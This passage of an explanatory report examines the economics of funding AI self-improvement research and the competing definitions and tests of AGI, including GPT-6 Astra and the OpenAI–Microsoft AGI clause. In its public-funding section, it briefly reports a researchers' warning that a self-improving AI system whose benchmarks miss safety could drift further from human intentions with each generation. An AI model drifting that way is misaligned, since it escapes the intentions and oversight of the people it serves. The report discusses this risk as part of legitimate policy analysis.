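The first three figures come from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), and OpenAI hasn't confirmed them. If they are right, OpenAI will spend roughly $80 billion in 2026, or $2.30 for every dollar of revenue. The five-year forecast comes from the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* and dates from September, before the higher estimate for 2026 appeared.

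Investors have to cover the difference. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reports that OpenAI is seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. At the 2026 spending rate, $20 billion would last a little over five months.

Anthropic is closer to covering its own costs. In its October filing for a stock market listing, it reported its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, for April to June 2026. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of this is an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors can exchange for shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

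The profit may not have lasted. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing quarterly operating losses of $567 million for Anthropic and $13.5 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's loss doesn't match its results for either of the first two quarters of 2026, so it's probably from a later quarter.

Self-improvement is part of what Anthropic's shareholders would be paying for. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the whole filing, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

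### When a funder should give up

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Ulrich Hege studied how long to keep funding an uncertain project in *The Financing of Innovation: Learning and Stopping* (2005). In their model, nobody knows whether the project can succeed or how long it would take. Each period without success makes the funder more pessimistic, until another payment is no longer worthwhile.

A simple version of the model gives an exact stopping date. Suppose success is worth *V*, each year of research costs *c*, and the project has the same chance of success every year, though the funder doesn't know what that chance is. The funder's initial beliefs follow a gamma distribution with two parameters, *α* and *β*. They work as if the funder had already watched *β* years of similar research and seen *α* successes. After *t* more years without success, the expected yearly chance is

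$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta+t}$$

(Strictly, this is a rate in continuous time, but for small values the difference is minor.) Another year is worth paying for as long as this chance multiplied by *V* exceeds *c*. The funder should therefore stop at

$$t=\frac{\alpha V}{c}-\beta$$

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 10 years, the expected chance starts at 10% a year. If AGI is worth $10 trillion and the research costs $0.5 trillion a year, somewhat less than the four technology companies' planned capital spending, the funder should stop after 1 × 10/0.5 − 10 = 10 years. By then the expected chance has fallen to 5%, and 5% of $10 trillion is $0.5 trillion, the cost of another year.

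If the cost doubled, the formula would give zero. The first year would only break even and every later year would lose money, so the funder should never start.

| *α* | *β* (years) | Value of success | Cost per year | Stop after | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $10 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 10 years | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | Never start | – |
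| 1 | 10 | $20 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 30 years | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5 | $10 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 5 years | 29% |
| 10 | 100 | $10 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 100 years | 99.9% |

A funder who follows the rule in the first row has a 50% chance of spending $5 trillion and getting nothing. The plan is still worthwhile on average, because the expected gain is $5 trillion and the expected cost, allowing for early success, is about $3.5 trillion. The formula doesn't include money already spent, so having lost $5 trillion is no reason to continue.

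The last two rows start with the same 10% expected chance as the first, but the funders differ in how sure they are of it. The unsure funder learns a lot from a few bad years and stops paying after five, while the confident one attributes those years to bad luck and would pay for a century. Funders of AGI are probably closer to the unsure one, since nobody has built it before.

Real investors may stop even earlier. In Bergemann and Hege's full model, the researcher controls the money and could divert it, so the investor has to leave the researcher a large enough share of the prize to prevent this. Funding then ends sooner than would be best for the two of them together. In the example, an investor who expected to keep only half of the $10 trillion would never fund the research at all.

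The simple model also assumes that everyone recognizes success when it comes, and that the chance of success doesn't change over time. The second assumption is the weaker one for AI, because chips and models improve every year. Clune, interviewed in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. That is roughly 5% a year for the first two years, then about 18% a year for the next three. A funder who agreed with him would be more willing to pay after two fruitless years than at the start. That funder might also consider waiting two years before paying anything, unless the later work is promising only because of the early work.

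Partial successes change the answer more than any of this. Suppose the funder sees *k* useful breakthroughs, each as likely in any year as AGI itself, and counts each one as equally good evidence. The expected chance becomes (*α* + *k*)/(*β* + *t*), and every breakthrough adds *V*/*c*, or 20 years, to the funding in the first row. The project can be worth starting even at double the cost, because an early breakthrough might show that it is more promising than it looked.

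A better coding agent is good evidence that AI can learn to code, but it may be only weak evidence that the same method leads to AGI. A funder who counts every benchmark record as a partial success could keep extending the deadline forever.

### Selling each model along the way

Large laboratories have a good reply to all this, which is that they don't depend on patience. They sell each model they build, and the sales pay for the next one. If these sales bring in *R* a year, the funder's real cost is *c* − *R*, and the stopping date becomes

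$$t=\frac{\alpha V}{c-R}-\beta$$

In the first row of the table, revenue that covered half the cost would extend the funding from 10 years to 30, and revenue that covered all of it would remove the stopping date. Anthropic came close to this in the spring of 2026, when its revenue exceeded its operating costs, including research.

This reply is limited because customers pay for what a model can do now. A company that relies on them has a reason to choose research that improves its next product, and open-ended search often looks bad by that standard. A manager who had to justify every branch by its expected sales would probably have dropped the two low-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. POET's simulated robots produced nothing that anyone would buy, though their successors might one day matter a great deal.

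Some self-improvement research quickly leads to products a company can sell. Better coding agents make good products, and they also speed up the company's own work. These incentives favor systems that improve at tasks with paying customers and clear tests, so Clune's approach, in which nobody chooses the goal, has little chance of funding from sales.

Start-ups with no sales have more freedom, but perhaps not for long, because once they have customers they face the same pressure as Anthropic. According to Bug's *Startup dobio 650 milijuna USD za AI koji se sam razvija*, Recursive's process is never supposed to be finished, but its chief executive, Richard Socher, also wants to build a sustainable company with products that people use.

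### What happened in earlier AI winters

Funders of AI have lost patience twice, and researchers call the periods that followed "AI winters". The first began in the 1970s, when governments paid for most of the research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones. Britain then cut its support at all but a few universities. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency moved money from undirected research to projects with military uses.

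This fits the learning-and-stopping model fairly well. Governments paid for years, saw less progress than researchers had predicted, and revised their expectations.

The second winter is a harder case for the laboratories, because by then companies were selling AI. Their main product was the expert system, a program that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from specialists. One, XCON, checked customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. But many expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases. The market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had a ten-year plan and about $400 million, ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

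Sales therefore don't guarantee continued funding. They replace a funder's doubts about AGI with customers' doubts about the product, and those can arrive faster.

Today's companies have far more revenue than the makers of expert systems did, but they have also promised to spend far more. Anthropic has $518 billion of computing commitments that it largely can't cancel (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). That is about eleven times its annualized revenue for April to June 2026. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. He notes that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it could survive some bad years, but not a long collapse in sales.

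Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off of AI shares in the autumn of 2026, as investors doubted that spending on data centers would pay off soon enough. Within a week, some of them cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The company was growing quickly, so they weren't responding to failed research.

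A new AI winter might have some benefits for open-ended search. The chips would still exist, and if companies needed fewer of them, rental prices would fall. Previous winters also left room for small, patient funders. In 2004 the Canadian institute CIFAR began supporting a group led by Geoffrey Hinton that worked on neural networks, which were then unfashionable. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network, and companies started spending heavily on the method.

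### A project that governments kept paying for

ITER, a fusion experiment under construction in southern France, shows that governments can fund research for decades without a result. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. They expected the machine to start up in 2016. In 2024, ITER's managers presented a plan to begin research operations in 2034 and experiments with the fuel needed for large amounts of fusion power in 2039. The machine won't generate electricity to sell.

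Most estimates of ITER's cost are above €20 billion, though they are uncertain because members mainly contribute parts instead of cash. OpenAI expects to burn more than that in 2026 alone.

ITER's members have committed to the project more firmly than investors in AI companies have to theirs. Under the treaty, no member could leave in the first ten years, and any that leaves later still owes its share of the construction costs. This commitment was probably necessary, because the United States had dropped out during an earlier design phase in the late 1990s before returning in 2003.

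But everyone can also check whether ITER has met its goal of producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Physicists have built many smaller machines of the same type and can predict reasonably well how a larger one should behave. A delay caused by a faulty component is little evidence about whether fusion works. ITER's funders therefore resemble the confident funder in the last row of the table, who treats bad years as bad luck.

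An open-ended search for AGI has no such target and no series of smaller successes to extrapolate from. Its funders couldn't call it 18 years late, because it would have no due date. If it hadn't succeeded by then, they also couldn't tell whether they had an engineering problem or a method that would never work. ITER is good evidence that governments can be patient with a defined project, but much weaker evidence that they would be patient with this search.

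### Should the public pay?

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that companies spend too little on research that others can easily copy, because they can't capture all the benefits of a discovery. This is the standard economic argument for public research funding, and it applies well to open-ended search, which produces many odd results of no immediate use to the person who found them. A public project could publish them all, including the failures. Zhang and colleagues released their code, but Anthropic has kept secret most of what drives its recent acceleration.

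Public funders could also be more patient than private ones, and could decide in advance when to review a project and what would make them stop. A government might also want a share in the technology, which is the kind of reason Britain gave for investing in Ineffable. The British Business Bank contributed only $20 million, less than 2% of the $1.1 billion round, according to CNA's *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing*. The government's Sovereign AI initiative also invested. In China, a Shanghai state fund has invested in three self-improvement start-ups, according to 虎嗅网. Buying shares lets the public profit from success, but small stakes give it little say over what the companies research or publish.

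One argument against public funding is that private companies already spend so much that public money would add little, except perhaps for research they neglect. This argument favors modest grants for open-ended search over a huge public program. A program of $500 billion a year would cost about ten times as much as the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research. The NIH's work also has a much better record of producing benefits.

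A stronger objection is that nobody should pay for this goal until researchers know how to reach it safely. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks fail to measure safety, a self-improving system could become less aligned with human intentions in each generation. To include this risk in the learning-and-stopping model, suppose AGI would bring $10 trillion of benefits but also a 5% chance of $100 trillion in damage, which is less than a year of the world's economic output. The expected damage is $5 trillion, which halves *V*, and the research in the example is then never worth starting. A private investor, who can't lose more than the original investment, would still count the full $10 trillion.

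This gives governments a reason to regulate the research as well as not to fund it, because companies can continue without public money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of the most advanced models. But as Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

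## What would count as AGI, and who decides?

A funder who plans to stop paying once a search for AGI succeeds has to be able to tell when it has succeeded, and people already disagree about whether AGI has been reached. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he personally thought so. Other researchers looked at the same model and test results and said it hadn't. The two sides disagreed at least as much about what "AGI" means as about what the model could do.

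### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The definition leaves open how to count work. Suppose an economy has ten engineers earning $200,000 a year each and thirty care workers earning $40,000 each. The engineers earn 62.5% of the pay but make up only a quarter of the workforce. A system that outperforms only the engineers would be AGI if work is counted by pay, but not if it is counted by number of workers.

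Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. Their *Levels of AGI* rates how well a system performs and the range of tasks it can handle. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels. To qualify for a level, a general system must reach it across most tasks.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Comparable to an unskilled person |
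| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

On this scale, the chatbots of 2024 were at Level 1. Level 2 is closest to what people usually mean by AGI, but it can be read in two ways. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human can't write a working program or interpret an X-ray, so a system could beat that standard and still be useless to a programmer or a doctor. A stricter reading compares the system with people who do each task professionally, such as the median programmer or the median radiologist. That standard is much harder to meet, and no person meets it, because nobody is as good as a typical professional at most tasks.

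*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The framework has ten abilities worth ten points each, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

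The framework is a list of tasks rather than a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a model by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. They also note that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, rather than anyone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would therefore presumably score below 100%, even though the standard is described as that of a well-educated adult.

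In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a system can perform well at a task just by practicing it enough. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, follows him in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, just as efficiently. Under this definition, a program that becomes a chess champion after a hundred million practice games may be less intelligent than a child who learns to play decently in an afternoon.

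Forecasters need criteria that someone can check. Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass four tests: a Turing test by text chat, a set of sentences that require common sense to understand, the SAT mathematics section at the 75th percentile, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, so a model trained on much of the internet would probably be disqualified even if it were good at mathematics.

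The harder Metaculus question requires AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, pass an exam across dozens of subjects, solve difficult programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes occupations that are mainly physical, but most of its panelists must judge that AI outperforms a professional in the top 10% in every other occupation.

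### GPT-6 Astra under four definitions

Most of the recent claims of AGI are about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. A week later, the AGI Society, which organizes the main research conference on AGI, collected the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In the tables below, "no result" means that neither ARC Prize's tests nor the scores in that collection cover the criterion.

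The first table takes the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues. Its last column lists related results, since Astra's scores come from other tests.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Related result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | No result |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
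| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the setup |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | No result |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | No result |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4% | 4% | No result |
| Vision | 0% | 4% | No result |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% | No result |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | No result |
| Total | 27% | 57% | No result |

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website two weeks before Astra came out. Even so, Astra's long-term memory is probably enough to decide whether it counts as AGI under their framework. The framework's sample questions require a system to recall yesterday's conversation, or to apply a format the user taught it earlier in the week. Forrester, a research firm that believes Astra is AGI, concedes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra lost what it had learned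 while playing the ARC games when the run ended. If Astra has no more long-term storage than GPT-5, it can't score above 90% even with full marks for everything else.

The second table covers the other three definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | Published result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | No result for work as a whole. 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam |
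| *Levels of AGI*, Level 2 | Matching the median skilled adult | No result |
| *Levels of AGI*, Level 2 | Doing so on most cognitive tasks | No result |
| ARC Prize | Learning as efficiently as a human | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
| ARC Prize | Being able to learn any skill that a human can | No result |

It is unclear whether Astra counts as AGI under the charter. Its score of 41.4% measures how much of a test it completed, but not whether people would have done better, and a few tests can't represent most of the economy. In the education newsletter *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) also finds no proof that Astra is better than people at most economically valuable work, and settles on the term "proto-AGI".

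*Levels of AGI* is the most favorable of the four. It requires adequate performance on most tasks, so a system with no long-term memory could still pass if the gap affected only a minority of them. But Morris and colleagues also stressed the ability to learn new skills, and someone who gave that a lot of weight would judge such a system more strictly. Nobody has published the broad comparison with skilled adults that would settle whether a system passes.

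By ARC Prize's definition, Astra has done very well on one narrow family of tasks. The 96% figure comes from the more favorable of the two setups, but ARC Prize accepts that Astra surpassed people on its measure of efficiency. It still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted by ACS, the Australian Computer Society, similarly says that the games measure adaptability, which is only part of human intelligence.

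ARC Prize's verdict also depends on what "efficiently" means, and ARC Prize counts actions inside the game. Joscha Bach, an early promoter of the term AGI, also considers everything a system consumed beforehand. He argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do while having read far less. Astra uses fewer actions than people do, but it has read far more.

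Astra is therefore not AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, has not been shown to be AGI under the charter's or ARC Prize's, and may be AGI under *Levels of AGI*. The results differ mainly because of Astra's missing memory, which rules it out under a definition that requires every ability but perhaps not under one that requires most of them.

### What the definitions disagree about

Whether a definition of AGI requires skill at "most" tasks or "every" task can matter more than the level of skill it requires. An AI might outperform 90% of professionals in 95 out of 100 non-physical occupations but perform very poorly in the other five. It would reach Level 3 on the DeepMind scale if the 100 occupations are a fair sample of cognitive tasks. But it would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test until it met the required standard in every occupation.

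A related question is whether a strong ability may make up for a weak one. Write *x<sub>i</sub>* for the share of full marks that a system gets on ability *i*. Hendrycks and colleagues report the ordinary average, which lets strengths offset weaknesses. A geometric mean doesn't, because a single zero makes the whole product zero:

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_i \qquad\qquad \text{geometric mean}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{10}x_i\right)^{1/10}$$

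GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57% and its geometric mean is 0%. The choice of mean doesn't affect when a system counts as AGI, because either one reaches 100% only when every ability does. Below 100%, both can mislead. If GPT-5 gained one point for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 49%. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the whole profile. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no ability to store memories would be severely impaired, like a person with amnesia.

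Researchers also disagree about whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The article also describes the "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to test the mind rather than the quality of the body. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence but fits the charter less well. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so a system that can't do them has to reach a majority of economically valuable work through other jobs.

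Definitions of AGI also differ on whether they count what a system can do or what it has done. Morris and colleagues count potential, so an AI could qualify before anyone used it. Others look for effects on the economy. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports the view of economists that real interest rates should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth, because people have less reason to save when they expect to be much richer soon, and companies have more reason to borrow.

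Interest rates are a good check on what investors believe, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But interest rates reflect expected growth, and a system could match a well-educated adult without causing explosive economic growth, for instance if it were expensive to run or regulators kept it out of many jobs. Revenue is also a poor test of AGI because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

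The last dispute is about whether to judge the model alone or the model with its tools. An AI with no lasting memory can keep its notes in a very long prompt, and an AI that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. An employer might not care, since people use notebooks and search engines too. Their objection is stronger where the workaround fails, and they argue that long prompts become too expensive and unreliable for jobs that build on weeks of experience.

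### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, whether a system counted as AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. The license would not cover anything that counted as AGI. OpenAI's published description of its structure later gave its nonprofit board the power to decide when the company had reached AGI.

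| Date | Who or what decides | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI, later explicitly its board | Microsoft's license to new technology |
| 2023 agreement, reported in 2024 | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | The same license |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, revenue payments and access to research methods |
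| April 2026 | Nobody, apparently | Little or nothing |

The first arrangement gave the decision to OpenAI's board, which had an interest in the outcome. The board could have kept the company's most valuable model from its largest investor by declaring AGI, and the charter's definition was loose enough to make such a declaration hard to challenge.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a newer, unpublished agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. According to the report, which Willison reproduces, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. This is a strange definition of intelligence, but it was a sensible protection for Microsoft, which couldn't lose its license before OpenAI had a system capable of repaying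 it in full. Because OpenAI was losing money, the test also made an early declaration of AGI very unlikely, although it required only the ability to generate the profits and not that OpenAI had already made them.

Under a new agreement in October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The verdict no longer controlled Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models, because its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include those built after AGI. But if the panel agreed that AGI had been reached, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, Azure. It would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments would stop.

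Press reports have put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. That would be about $7 billion of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI has forecast for 2026. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, then worth about $135 billion, didn't depend on whether AGI was judged to have been reached.

The panel was an improvement on a board judging its own company, but Microsoft didn't announce who would sit on it, who would choose its members or what definition they would apply. The panel could reject a declaration by OpenAI but couldn't act without one, so it would have no role if OpenAI built AGI and preferred not to announce it.

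The arrangement lasted six months. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the clause no longer applies. They are probably right about the money and the exclusivity, but the announcement doesn't mention the research methods either, so part of the old clause may still apply.

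When OpenAI's president spoke of AGI four months later, his words therefore had little or no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft, though a year earlier they might have set off a dispute worth billions.

### A proposal for judging claims

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that more evidence about AI won't settle such disputes. Definitions based on performance, psychological abilities and learning efficiency use different measures, so improving one measure doesn't correct the others. He compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, such as art or democracy. People who use these words are evaluating as well as describing, and may still disagree after agreeing on every fact.

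The DAF-AGI framework is a method for rating an existing definition of AGI on five criteria for how well it would work as a public standard. It doesn't include a new definition. A separate audit then covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it.

Aguilera Briones demonstrates the method on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He uses evidence from 2024 and 2025.

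| Kind of definition | Does it certify the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of capabilities | No |
| Psychological profile | No |
| Efficiency in learning skills | No |
| Economic | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing labor |
| Rejects the term as too vague | Refuses to answer yes or no |

The claim sounds strong because it includes the "well-educated adult" from the psychological definition, but its standard is the easier one of doing well on many tasks. A good response is to ask which tasks a well-educated adult can do that the AI can't.

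The audit is the more useful half of the proposal. In the October 2025 agreement, for example, two companies with money at stake wrote the rules, one of them had to start the process, outsiders could check the result, and the same two companies could change everything, which they did. A panel might still have reached the right verdict, but a regulator shouldn't simply adopt a verdict reached in this way. Aguilera Briones wants public institutions to be able to contest and revise definitions they import from companies, a capacity he calls "definitional sovereignty".

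He chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration by himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores. A government that applied the framework would have a clearer view of its options but would still have to choose a definition itself.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some researchers think AGI has existed for several years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already qualified, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser explains, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator counts as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but not very good.

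This view is consistent and close to the original meaning of the words, but it makes AGI much less important. Level 1 on the DeepMind scale already covers systems of this kind, and nobody would spend hundreds of billions of dollars to reach something that exists.

In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 AGI on the day of its release. He suggested that people ask it a lot of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Under this test, each user judges the model by its performance. The test can't detect the lack of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5 a few months later, because a model that answers brilliantly may still retain nothing from one day to the next.

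The claims of September 2026 came from people with more at stake. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his prediction that people would later date AGI's creation to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. He went further in an interview, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." But OpenAI made no formal declaration, and Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. He was not applying the charter, which would require a comparison with human workers. The five-level scale OpenAI showed employees in 2024 would not have helped him either. It runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organization, and Fortune (2024) noted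 that AGI isn't on it.

Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that Huang mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors used to train Astra and the 400,000 on their way. He had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Neither the number of processors nor the popularity of agents is evidence of AGI under any of the definitions above, though Huang's interest in selling chips doesn't make him wrong.

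AGI Society found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same objection within hours and called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on for a bet, with success on eight counting as strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two.

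Forrester replies that Marcus is moving the goalposts, since he also helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Forrester has a point about the bet, whose ten tasks include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel. An AI may fail only two of the ten, so it would have to succeed at at least one of those three, which almost no human can do. But the definition Marcus helped write doesn't require anything comparable, and Astra probably fails to meet it too.

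Forrester at least wrote down its criteria in advance, defining AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It finds that Astra builds tools well, only just meets the standard for learning, and collaborates unreliably. It bases its verdict on the first of four stages, "competent AGI", which it describes as effective within a specific domain under close supervision. A system that needs close supervision isn't "highly autonomous" in the charter's sense, and it's hard to call a system general if it works within a specific domain.

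People who expect AGI soon raise a more substantial objection. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, lists continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The first two correspond to the zero score in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. Hassabis has a commercial interest in playing down a rival's model, but he described these weaknesses of AI in April, months before Astra came out, and his own company's models share them.

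By November the argument had moved on to superintelligence. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Elon Musk responded that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*).

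Musk and LeCun could both be right about the facts, because Musk was judging AI by its greatest achievement and LeCun by how quickly it learns an ordinary physical skill. *From AGI to ASI* defines superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually every task, which excludes systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as AlphaGo. Musk's evidence doesn't show that AI meets this definition. LeCun's example is a stronger objection to claims of superintelligence than to claims of AGI, because several definitions of AGI don't require a machine to drive.

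## How could a test show that AGI had arrived?

Even if everyone agreed on one definition of AGI, no existing test could show that a particular system met it. Some tests measure the wrong thing, and most cover too few kinds of task to support a claim about human abilities in general.

### What passing the Turing test shows

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, then has to say which is which. Turing compared this with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether the interrogator would be fooled as often by the computer as by the man.

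In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave interrogators five minutes to talk to both a person and a machine. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with that prompt and 36% of the time without it, while guessing would produce 50%.

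Judges in a Turing test took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a human about as often as the far more capable GPT-4o (23% against 21%). GPT-4o had no persona to play, so the test seems to reward manner more than ability. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the winning models succeeded by making the kinds of mistakes people make. He thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

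Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no time limit. Their interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but correctly told a man from a woman in only 16 of 37. Turing's test compares how often interrogators are wrong in the two kinds of game, so the model failed badly.

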